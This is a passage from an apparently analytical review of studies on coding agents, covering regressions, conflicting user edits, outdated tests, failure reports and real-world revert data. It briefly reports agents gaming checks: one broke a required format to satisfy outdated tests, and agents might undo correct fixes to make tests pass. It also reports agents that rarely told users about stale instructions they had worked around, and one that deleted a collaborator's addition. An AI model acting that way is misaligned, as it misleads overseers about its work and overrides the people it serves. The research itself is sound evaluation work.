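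The conflicting edit lowered the success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In a control experiment with seven of the models, the user instead made a small edit that helped towards the solution. Their average success rate changed by only 0.1 points, whereas conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2. The helpful edit arrived only once, so the two conditions differ in more than the edit's content. But even a single conflicting edit with its message lowered MiniMax M2.7's success rate by 12 points.

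Tan and colleagues also separated the edit from the message, running each of four models once per condition.

| Model | Working alone | Message only | Edit only | Edit and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.5% | 73.0% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

Differences of two or three points could easily be chance here. Most of MiniMax M2.7's large loss occurs even without any message, so the user's insistence is not the main cause.

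The researchers audited 526 runs in which a model failed a task that it had solved when working alone. The user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of them, or about 333 runs. The paper's introduction gives 63.3% as the share of failed runs that kept the conflicting code, but the figure covers only the audited runs. Those 333 runs are 6% of all 5,399 runs with a conflicting edit. The number that kept the edit is probably higher, because the scores imply roughly 1,800 failed runs in total and the audit did not cover the rest.

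SWE-Touch treats the original issue as the current requirement and the user's edit as a mistake. In real work, an edit that a user makes on purpose and then defends could well be a correction, and an agent that reverted it would be overruling the person it works for. In the Django case in *SWE-Shift*, the agent made this mistake when it deleted a collaborator's addition that it should have kept. An agent that always kept or always reverted other people's edits would fail either SWE-Touch or the Django case. It could ask the user which requirement holds, but SWE-Touch doesn't measure whether agents ask.

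### Tests that lock in a fault

A test can also preserve the wrong behaviour, particularly if a model based its expected results on faulty code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) inserted small faults into 145 past pull requests from three Python libraries. The study kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines, having seen the faulty code but not the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions.

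| Library | Passes only on the faulty code | Passes only on the correct code | Passes on both | Fails on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 64.6% | 15.9% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 69.5% | 19.7% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 41.4% | 37.0% |

Charoosaei and colleagues call a test fault-enforcing if it passes only on the faulty code, which means it fails once the fault is fixed. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error.

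The usual way of generating tests makes such results more likely. The model revises each test until it passes on the current code, and most tools discard any test that never does. When the code is faulty, a test that passes either misses the fault or depends on it. The few tests in the table that caught a fault are there only because the researchers kept tests that failed, which an ordinary tool would have discarded.

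A test that enforces a fault is hard to correct because it fails as soon as someone fixes the fault. Since the test has passed ever since it was added, the failure looks just like a regression. An agent told to keep all tests passing may then undo the correct fix or change the code just to make the test pass. Claude Fable 5 did something similar in the lkml case, where it broke a required format to satisfy two outdated tests. Unlike a benchmark, an ordinary project has nobody to remove such tests in advance.

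Such tests can also last a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through the library's later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only with the fault present. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, which removed the fault without revealing that the test was wrong.

Every test in the experiment came from code with a known fault, so the 8% to 17% is not the share of all model-written tests that are wrong. The faults were artificial, and a stronger model might recognise more of them. The experiment also did not measure how often such a test would block a correction, because no agent was asked to fix a fault while its test was in place.

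The same thing can happen when a new requirement makes previously correct behaviour wrong. Suppose an agent adds weight-based delivery fees but leaves in the line that makes delivery free for orders above 50. If it then writes a test by running the program on a 3 kg order worth 80 and recording the result, the test will expect a fee of zero. When the owner complains that heavy parcels ship free, the correct fix will make this test fail.

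### Missing the contradiction or resolving it wrongly

In each of these experiments, an agent could fail because it missed the contradiction or because it noticed it and followed the wrong source. Claude Code's replies in Xu and Wu's experiment clearly show the second kind of failure. Without the added sentence, it named the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the outdated file. One reply listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Since Claude Code already noticed the conflicts, the added sentence must have worked mainly by specifying which source to follow.

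Codex named the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies. It must have detected the mismatch in the 20 runs where it rewrote code to match the file. In the other 60, it followed the file without mentioning the conflict, so it may have missed it or detected it without reporting it. With the sentence, Codex reported conflicts in every run. The sentence contained both a rule about which source to follow and an instruction to look for conflicts, so the experiment can't show whether Codex needed the rule, the instruction, or both.

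Outdated tests that still pass provide better evidence that agents fail to notice conflicts. The agents that Shang and colleagues tested were much worse at finding these tests than those a code change had broken, where their average F1 was 59.9%. A simple script that flagged every test calling the changed code found 59% of the outdated tests that still passed, while the agents found 42%. Fewer than 2% of the tests the script flagged were outdated, so it would be a poor replacement for an agent, but its result shows that many of the tests the agents missed had a visible link to the change.

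Even an error message may not alert an agent to an outdated instruction. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents usually passed the output of the old test command through another program to shorten it. That program finished normally, so the system reported success although no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the old command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Agents got past the outdated path in 130 of the 133 runs that used it, usually within a few steps, but they told the user about it in only 21. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same wrong line.

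An agent can also notice that existing code contradicts the requirement, try to fix the code and still fail. In SWE-Touch, Claude Opus 4.8 changed or removed the user's edit in 79.3% of its audited failures, and its most common fault was an incorrect replacement. MiniMax M2.7 changed or removed the edit in only 18.0% of its failures. Telling an agent that the edit is wrong might therefore help MiniMax M2.7 much more than Opus.

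Extra information can help tell these causes apart. Yuan and colleagues gave three models a list of the files that contained obsolete code, but didn't say which lines were obsolete. GPT-6.1 Sol then solved 27.5% of the 40 tasks, up from 15.0%, so finding the code had been part of its difficulty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 20.0% to 17.5%, a difference of one task, so it probably had more trouble deciding what to delete than finding it.

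The same approach would work for a changed requirement. One group of agents could get only the weight-based request. A second could also learn that AGENTS.md and the code disagree about delivery fees, and a third could learn both this and that the weight rule is current. If the second group did better than the first, the first group had been missing the contradiction. Any further gain in the third group would come from knowing which rule is current. AGENTS.md should be out of date in half the projects and the code in the other half, so that an agent couldn't succeed by always trusting the same source.

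## What failure reports and added checks recover

In most of the experiments so far, nobody told the agent when its code was wrong. A user who tries the software can send a failure report, which gives the agent another chance. Developers can also add checks that catch damage before the agent finishes. Both can raise the share of tasks that agents complete, but a repair can also break something else.

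### Staged requests and failure reports

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 software projects. Each task develops one feature over two to eight stages. In one task from Excalidraw, a drawing program, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later for connectors that reroute when someone drags a shape. If a connector stays in its old position, the user sends a failure report.

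Twelve models, all running in Claude Code, attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the agent received every requirement at the start and worked in one session. In the second, it received the requirements in stages but got no feedback on its mistakes. In the third, it received the requirements in stages along with failure reports. After each response, a program tested the code against all the requirements so far, and a language model described up to two of the problems as a user would see them, without revealing the hidden tests. The agent could revise its work at most twice before the next request.

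The final requirements and tests were the same in all three conditions. A run succeeded only if it met every requirement and the project's original tests still passed.

| Condition | Successful runs | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything specified at the start | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| Staged requests | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| Staged requests and failure reports | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

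Staging the requests added about 11 points (95% interval 6 to 19), and failure reports added about 12 more (8 to 17).

The first gain seems to contradict Yan and colleagues' finding that agents did worse with gradual requests than with a complete paper. But the conversations in that study left some requirements unstated, while FeatureLoop's stages eventually supply them all. Staging also gave FeatureLoop's agents more turns, and they used nearly twice as many tokens. Some of the gain may come from this extra work, since no agent was given both the full specification and the same number of turns.

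The second gain is similarly ambiguous, because each report came with another attempt. The runs also varied by chance. In 119 combinations of model and task, the agent succeeded with reports enabled and failed without them, but in 57 of these the successful run never received a report. In 28 other combinations, the agent succeeded only without reports.

Of the 732 runs with reports enabled, 369 never needed one, and all of those succeeded. The other 363 received at least one report, and 100 of them (27.5%) succeeded. So reports can account for at most 100 successes, or 13.7 percentage points, and a few of those agents might have succeeded without a report. That is consistent with a true gain of about 12 points.

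### Repairs that stop short or do not last

Most reports did not lead to a complete repair. Feng and colleagues recorded 733 stages that failed after the agent's first response and led to a report. In 113 of these stages (15.4%), the agent got everything required so far working within two revisions, 95 on the first and 18 on the second.

The 15.4% recovery rate probably understates how often agents can repair a new fault. Each stage's tests include all earlier requirements, so a fault that the agent never fixes can make every later stage fail too. The nine TypeScript tasks produced 354 of the failed stages, and agents recovered only 14 of them. In the other tasks, agents recovered 99 of 379 failed stages, or 26%.

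Agents repaired 91 of the 455 later requirements that had failed at first, but after 19 of those repairs (20.9%), another stated requirement was unmet. In some cases the other requirement had never worked, and in others an edit had broken it.

Requirements that had passed could also fail later in the task. The benchmark rechecked 642 of them at later stages, and 73 (11.4%) failed at least once. This rate covers the rest of a task, so it isn't comparable with the 2.5% of single requests on which BOBA-Bench's agents broke older behaviour.

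Repairs fell short partly because agents often tested the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues reviewed all 263 runs that failed despite having reports enabled. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent had not tested the feature the way a user would reach it, or had tested a substitute. In one example, the agent's test of an internal function that merged data passed, but the live service still used the old behaviour, so the reported problem remained.

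The results for individual models suggest that repairing failures and preserving working behaviour are separate abilities.

| Model | Successful runs | Failed stages repaired | Working requirements preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% | 7 of 58 (12.1%) | 57 of 57 (100%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.5% | 14 of 57 (24.6%) | 52 of 62 (83.9%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.5% | 7 of 58 (12.1%) | 61 of 62 (98.4%) |
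| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5% | 4 of 47 (8.5%) | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 63.9% | 18 of 73 (24.7%) | 33 of 46 (71.7%) |

The two DeepSeek models completed the same number of tasks, but V4 repaired twice as many failed stages as V4.1 and broke ten working requirements to V4.1's one. Grok 4.6 had the highest repair rate of the twelve models and the lowest preservation rate. In a task from NextChat, a chat application, it repaired the first stage after a failure report, then introduced a crash while working on the second. It added features for four more stages without fixing the crash and ended with one of six requirements working.

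These percentages depend on which failures each model had. A model that often breaks simple things has more easy repairs to make, which could explain part of Grok's high repair rate. The counts are also small, so the difference between the DeepSeek models is clearer for preservation than for repair.

Each new request in FeatureLoop adds to the earlier requirements without changing or removing any, so when an old test fails, the code is at fault. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure how well agents use failure reports when a new request conflicts with earlier requirements and some of the old behaviour should be removed.

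### How much a failure report has to say

FeatureLoop's reports describe a symptom. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested a much shorter message on its chains of 20 requests. The message said that "external verification" of the last submission had failed and told the agent to fix the code to meet the previous specification. Whenever a test from the chain was failing, the agent received this message and the specification in a new conversation. It had one chance to repair the code before the next request. The last request in each chain got no repair round.

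The table compares two attempts at each of the 280 chains, one with the message and one without it. A chain counts as completed if the final code passes every test.

| Model | Chains completed, no message | Chains completed, with message | Chains with a regression, no message | Chains with a regression, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
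| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all ten | 50.6% | 59.4% | 35.4% | 40.8% |

The message raised completion for all ten models, by 1 to 22 points, and the gain was statistically clear for seven. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of newly failing tests passed again after the next request without the message, compared with 28% to 60% with it. But the share of chains with at least one regression also rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points, and that rise was statistically clear for four.

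Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the message. In a separate comparison, the researchers restored the code to each point where a test had been failing and tried both messages. The message that named the tests added only their identifiers, not their contents or error messages.

| Model and message | Faults repaired in one round | Rounds that broke a working test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, "failed" only | 16.8% | 7.2% |
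| Claude Opus 5.5, failing tests named | 44.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "failed" only | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, failing tests named | 37.1% | 12.6% |

When the agents were told only "failed", four rounds of feedback repaired just 28.8% of the faults for Opus 5.5 and 14.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With no other information, an agent has to find the mistake in work it has already judged correct. The name of a failed test can show it where to look. For example, when GPT-5.6 broke the decorators in the cleo library, one of the hidden tests that failed was called `test_argument_decorator`.

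Rounds were more likely to break a working test when the message named tests, but they also produced many more repairs. As a result, the number of rounds that broke a working test per repaired fault was lower with the named message than with the bare one. It fell from about 0.43 to 0.27 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.39 to 0.34 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tested still more detailed feedback. Agents built a web server that stores and returns data, then received up to 100 follow-up instructions. Each instruction combined several changes, such as adding a field, renaming or deleting a type of record, or changing the limits on a value. A run ended when the agent failed a round and had no retries left. The study tested seven openly available models on 20 such sequences.

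The next table gives the average number of rounds passed, counting the initial server as the first round, for the two strongest models in the OpenCode harness. The most detailed feedback gave the error for each failed check, including the expected result.

| Model | No retries | Two retries, told only that tests failed | Two retries, with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 57.0 |
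| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.1 | 2.8 | 39.4 |

Extra attempts alone took GLM-5 only from 4.5 rounds to 10.7, so most of the improvement came from the details. These averages exaggerate the change in reliability because one failure ends a run. If GLM-5 were equally likely to fail at every round, the three results would correspond to failure rates of about 18%, 9% and 1% per round.

The detailed errors may also have helped agents get around a mistake in the benchmark. The agents' instructions require error code 400 when an action isn't allowed in a record's current state, and 409 when some other condition isn't met. The paper reverses the two codes in its description of the tests and in its example of detailed feedback. This may be only a slip in the paper. But if the tests used the reversed codes, an agent that followed its instructions would fail until an error message gave it the expected code, and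 part of the gain would have little to do with the agents' own mistakes.

Sobal and colleagues note that users can seldom give such detailed feedback. It requires a test for each requirement, and an agent with those tests could have run them itself.

### Why repair rounds can break working code

BOBA-Bench attributes the extra regressions to starting each repair in a new conversation, where the agent has to work out what its earlier code was for before it can fix it. Two other factors may also contribute. Each repair round adds edits, any of which can break something, and repairs leave more tests passing, so there are more tests that can regress.

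An experiment with false alarms helps separate these causes. The researchers sometimes sent the "failed" message after work that had passed every hidden test. When the agent received the false alarm in a new conversation, it broke a working test in 3.5% to 11.4% of the unnecessary repair rounds, depending on the model and how often false alarms occurred. When two GPT models received it in the same conversation as the original work, they broke something in 1.4% and 1.7% of rounds. None of this work needed repair, so the difference supports the researchers' explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the first range covers more models.

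The agents almost always changed correct code after a false alarm. In the continuous conversations, GPT-5.6 resubmitted its code unchanged after 1.4% of false alarms and GPT-6 Astra after 0.7%. Nearly all their changes were harmless, but the rare damage accumulates over many rounds. On 100 of the chains, accurate messages had raised GPT-5.6's completion from 44% to 60%. Completion was 58% when a false alarm followed one in ten correct submissions, and 47% when one followed every second correct submission.

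A user can raise the same kind of false alarm by complaining about behaviour they asked for and then forgot about. An agent that edits after every complaint without checking the earlier requests would then change correct code.

### Pointing agents to the tests at risk

A failure report comes after the agent has already broken something. An agent could prevent some regressions by running the relevant existing tests before it submits, but a large project may have too many to run after every edit. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the tests an edit is most likely to affect.

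The tool first reads a project's Python files and builds a graph of its functions, classes and tests. The graph records calls between functions, imports between files and inheritance between classes. The tool then links tests to code, mainly by name, so `test_delivery.py` goes with `delivery.py`. If several files match, it picks the one in the nearest folder.

When a file changes, the tool looks for affected tests in four ways and scores each match:

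score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

The weight reflects the kind of link, and the confidence reflects how reliable such links usually are. The developers chose both by judgement and later adjusted them.

| Link between the test and the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test checks the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
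| The test reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Suppose an agent edits the function that calculates the shop's delivery fee. A test of that function scores 0.97. A test of the checkout total, which calls the fee function, scores 0.66. The tool keeps the highest score for each test and selects up to 50 tests by default. It writes the links to a text file. The agent gets a 20-line instruction to fix the bug, search the file for related tests, run them and fix any failures.

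Alonso and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that ran on consumer hardware. They compared the approach with the ordinary prompt and with one that told the agent to write tests first but not which existing tests to run.

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Instructions to write tests first | Those instructions and the test map |
|---|---|---|---|
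| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a submitted change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Old tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |

With the map, the share of old tests broken was 70% lower than with the ordinary prompt, but the agent solved two fewer tasks. Nearly all of the reduction, 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests, comes from two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library. With the ordinary prompt, the agent broke all 322 old tests in one and all 80 in the other. With the map, it broke 12 in the first and submitted nothing for the second. Without these two tasks, the share broken is 1.8% with the ordinary prompt and 1.7% with the map.

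The number of submissions that broke something hardly changed, at 26 of 86 with the ordinary prompt and 25 of 74 with the map. Alonso and colleagues prefer to count broken tests because breaking 322 is worse than breaking one. That is reasonable, but a single bad edit can break hundreds of tests, so the result depends on a few extreme cases. The map may help avoid these rare cases, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes ordinary regressions less common.

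They also suggest that the agent withheld changes more often when the map showed a risk, which would explain the extra tasks with no submission. But the agent submitted about as few changes when it had the instructions to write tests first without the map, so the longer instructions alone could have caused the drop.

A second experiment used a different small model on 25 tasks. With the map, the agent solved eight tasks instead of six and submitted changes for 17 instead of 10. The agent caused no regressions with or without the map, so this experiment couldn't show whether the map prevents them. Stronger models may find the relevant tests without help.

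### Separate agents for planning, editing and testing

Another way to prevent damage is to limit what the editing agent may change. *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. The planner reads the instruction and the code and lists the required changes, along with constraints such as keeping existing function signatures (the names and inputs by which other code calls them). The editor makes exactly the listed changes and no others. The verifier then runs the tests.

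If a test fails, a program with fixed rules turns the error log into a short report with the test's name, the expected and actual values, and a suggested repair. The editor can try again, up to three iterations.

The system completed 68.6% of 445 small editing tasks with instructions in five languages, compared with 60.0% for a single agent with the same model (GPT-4.1), tests and iteration limit. About 51% of tasks passed on the first attempt, and the repair loop added the other 17 points. Since the single agent also saw test results, access to tests doesn't explain its lower score. The division of roles and the structured reports could each have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

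Tarshish and colleagues also sorted the failures into four categories. None of SAFEdit's failures were regressions in any language, while the single agent had some regressions in most languages. The researchers conclude that dividing the work reduces unintended damage.

These labels are weak evidence about regressions. GPT-4.1 chose them, and no person checked them. Each failed task got only one label, so a regression could be hidden if the agent also misread an instruction. Another category covers changes that the agent made in only some of the necessary places. Renaming a function without updating the code that calls it falls into this category, but it also breaks working code. Comparing the results of the old tests before and after each edit would have been more informative.

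SAFEdit's verifier runs real tests, which matters because models are poor at judging finished code without them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and were right 53% of the time overall. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. A second agent that reviews code this way would miss many real faults or raise many false alarms.

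### When the old tests are wrong

All these aids depend on tests, so they can mislead an agent when an instruction has changed what the tests should expect. The risk is clearest with TDAD. After the shop's correction, TDAD's map would point the agent to the outdated test at 50, and the agent's instructions are to fix failures. It could easily make the test pass by making delivery free again, much as Claude Fable 5 broke the required format in the lkml project.

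Alonso and colleagues could not have measured this drawback directly, because SWE-bench Verified leaves obsolete tests out of its grading. If an agent preserved the obsolete behaviour, the task would count as unsolved.

SAFEdit would have the same problem in a project with outdated tests. The tests supplied in its experiment already matched the requested edit. With the shop's old test, the editor would receive a report listing an expected fee of 0 and an actual fee of 5. In a similar example in the paper, the suggested repair is to "modify the logic to match the expected calculation". Following that advice here would undo the correction. The planner's constraints could also hinder the editor if resolving a conflict required changing a function signature that the plan had marked to be kept.

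BOBA-Bench's message is safer in one respect, because its grader drops obsolete tests. But the message forbids the agent to modify or create test files. In an ordinary project, that rule would stop the agent from updating the test at 50, so the next agent would see a misleading failure.

Of these aids, only StaminaBench's feedback is designed to update automatically when requirements change. A program applies each change to a formal specification and generates new tests from the updated version. Few projects have a specification precise enough for this, so in most projects a person or an agent would have to decide which old tests the new instruction affects.

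TDAD's map could help with that decision if the agent used it before editing. The agent would check whether the new instruction changes each linked test's expected result. It would rewrite the test at 50, leave the tests at 20 and 80 unchanged, and run all three after the edit. The links might also reveal outdated tests that still pass, as the simple script in Shang and colleagues' study did. The agent would also need to know that the owner's latest instruction is the current source, much as the sentence about stale instruction files told agents to trust the code.

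## What records of real use show

Benchmark builders know what each instruction was meant to change and can test the result. Researchers who study real projects have only records such as conversations between users and agents, submitted code and later edits to that code. From these they can estimate how often something went wrong, but they can seldom tell whether it was a missed requirement, a regression or stale behaviour.

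### Complaints during coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records their conversations with an agent and links them to the resulting commits, and had agreed to make the logs public. They are therefore early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Sessions in which the user abandons all of the agent's work are never logged, so some of the worst failures are missing.

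Users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions while the agent was working are included. A language model sorted the pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. "Failure report" means much the same as in the earlier sections, with examples such as "this still doesn't work". "Correction" is broader, covering both "I said X not Y", which repeats an old requirement, and "actually, let's do X instead", which changes it. The labels therefore separate reported faults from other complaints, but not changed requirements from misunderstandings.

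Baumann and colleagues give only a combined rate, 46%, for the three kinds of pushback. A breakdown would be unreliable because the model's labels matched those of human experts on only 67 of 100 test messages. The combined rate is also a rough estimate, since the model correctly distinguished pushback from ordinary messages in 79 of 100 cases.

Another label, "mind changer", comes closer to describing a conflict. It applies to users who change the goal or requirements partway through a session, for example by asking the agent first to hide a command and then to remove it. Sessions with this label make up 4.6% of those in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. But the label describes a user's main behaviour over a whole session, so a session with one changed requirement would usually get a different label. Conflicts probably occur in more sessions than these figures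 suggest.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The 20,574 sessions they studied came from early SWE-chat data and a larger set of published chat histories. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread the user's intent in 27% and written faulty code in 18%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

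Regressions fall mostly under faulty code, a category that also includes new features that never worked. About 6.5% of all episodes involved damage to the code that someone had to repair before work could continue, such as a broken build or a regression. In another 4.3%, the agent lost track of earlier context and, for instance, brought back an old visual style. There is no category for changed requirements, and if an agent handles a change well, the user has nothing to object to.

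Chat logs also omit regressions that users didn't notice. A regression is easy to overlook when the new feature works and only older behaviour breaks, as often happened in BOBA-Bench.

### Breaking changes by type of work

Project histories can show damage that nobody mentioned in a conversation. Most studies of these histories use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the findings are about agents that are now well over a year old.

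Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched the Python pull requests in AIDev for potential breaking changes. These are edits to the parts of a program that other code calls, such as removing a function or changing its inputs. After filtering by type of work, they had 4,798 agent pull requests and 1,026 human ones. They analyzed these by patch, meaning one commit's changes to one file. Agents made a potential breaking change in 3.45% of 23,333 patches, and people did in 7.40% of 36,991.

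| Type of work | Agent patches with a breaking change | Human patches with a breaking change |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents had higher rates for refactoring and chores than for new features, while the opposite was true for people. Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents need closer review when they do maintenance work. The advice is sensible, but the human figures are a weak comparison because a few very large pull requests could have skewed them. Human pull requests averaged about 36 patches each, compared with about 5 for agents.

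A breaking change is not always a regression. If the user asked the agent to replace a feature, they may have wanted the old function removed. This method would also miss regressions that don't change any function's name or inputs, such as when an agent raises the shop's free-delivery threshold from 50 to 51.

The types of work don't match the three kinds of instruction either. A new feature is usually an extension, and a bug fix often responds to a failure report, but corrections and conflicts have no label of their own. No published study of pull requests appears to separate corrections from extensions, so real-use data can't yet confirm or contradict what EvoCode-Bench suggests about them.

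### What reviewers see before a merge

A pull request normally has to pass review before someone merges it into the project's main code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Other agents were the only reviewers for 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

The low human share is partly due to the choice of projects. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. But 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests.

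Duma and colleagues did not assess the quality of the code or the reviews, so their study can't show whether a reviewer would catch a regression. Their "human review" category includes detailed criticism but also messages as short as "thanks". A maintainer may also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

Some faults are found before a merge. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 45.1% of 475 merged agent pull requests were revised after submission, most often to fix bugs. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) links many rejected or abandoned fixes to failing tests and incomplete repairs. Merged code is therefore a selected and partly corrected sample of what agents write.

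This filter's selectivity varies widely. The table uses figures from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of 37,623 pull requests from AIDev. The last column is the share of merged pull requests followed within 90 days by a revert, a commit that undoes an earlier one.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
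| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Human | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

Copilot's revert rate is close to the human rate, but maintainers merged only 43% of its pull requests. If they had accepted its pull requests as often as people's, its revert rate might have been higher.

People also choose which tasks to give agents. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were smaller than human ones and suggested task selection as a possible reason. Kraishan also notes that users may give agents limited, well-specified tasks. A low failure rate could therefore be due to easy work, and a difference between two agents could be due to how people use them.

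### Reverts and fixes after a merge

In Kraishan's figures, Codex's changes were reverted about half as often as human changes, and Devin's were reverted somewhat more often than human changes. The other three agents did not differ clearly from people. However, the human pull requests came from 810 projects in which agents had opened only 9,750 pull requests in total. The Codex rate covers 17,756 merged changes, so at least 45% of them came from other projects, where there were no human changes to compare them with.

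The method for detecting reverts is also imprecise. Kraishan looked for later commits to a pull request's most-changed file whose messages suggested a revert. Such a commit may have undone someone else's work on the same file, and the search missed faulty code that a developer rewrote without calling it a revert.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) checked whether later bug fixes repaired an earlier change. They first looked for fixes merged within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model, tested against human judgements, to compare each fix with the earlier change.

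| Merged changes | Later fix to a shared file | Fix that repaired the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,012 by agents | 20.9% | 3.68% |
| 4,063 by people | 14.7% | 2.34% |

Most fixes to a file that an earlier change had also touched did not correct a fault in that change, so revert counts that don't check for this could be far too high. Within the same project, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The confirmed rates are minimums, because they leave out slower fixes, fixes in other files and faults nobody found. They also combine features that never worked with regressions in older behaviour.

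A study with newer data and a longer follow-up also found more fixes to agent code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at about the same overall rate, but the rate of changes or removals to fix a problem was 49% higher for agent-written lines (interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The difference in reverts was too uncertain to interpret.

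Xia and Miller call this kind of work "corrective maintenance", which is different from a correction as defined earlier. They classified commits mainly by their messages and the types of file changed. If the shop's developer described the new charge on orders of exactly 50 as a "fix", they would count the old line as faulty, even though it was right when the agent wrote it.

The result also depends on how researchers classify the commits. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the designs of five such studies on one dataset, and each result changed when they altered one measurement choice. Like Xia and Miller, they found no clear overall difference within projects, but whether agent code needed more fixes depended on the classifier. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (kappa 0.38), while language models agreed much better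 (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model only for unclear cases. Their own check of this method gave a kappa of 0.94, but it covered 100 commits labelled by one person.

Two other studies found no sign that agents introduce more bugs than people do. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agent and human pull requests introduced bugs at mostly indistinguishable rates. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files in which a person had fixed a bug and identified who made the commit just before the fix. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. However, revert rates in that study varied by agent, and OpenHands commits were reverted at a 34% higher rate than human ones.

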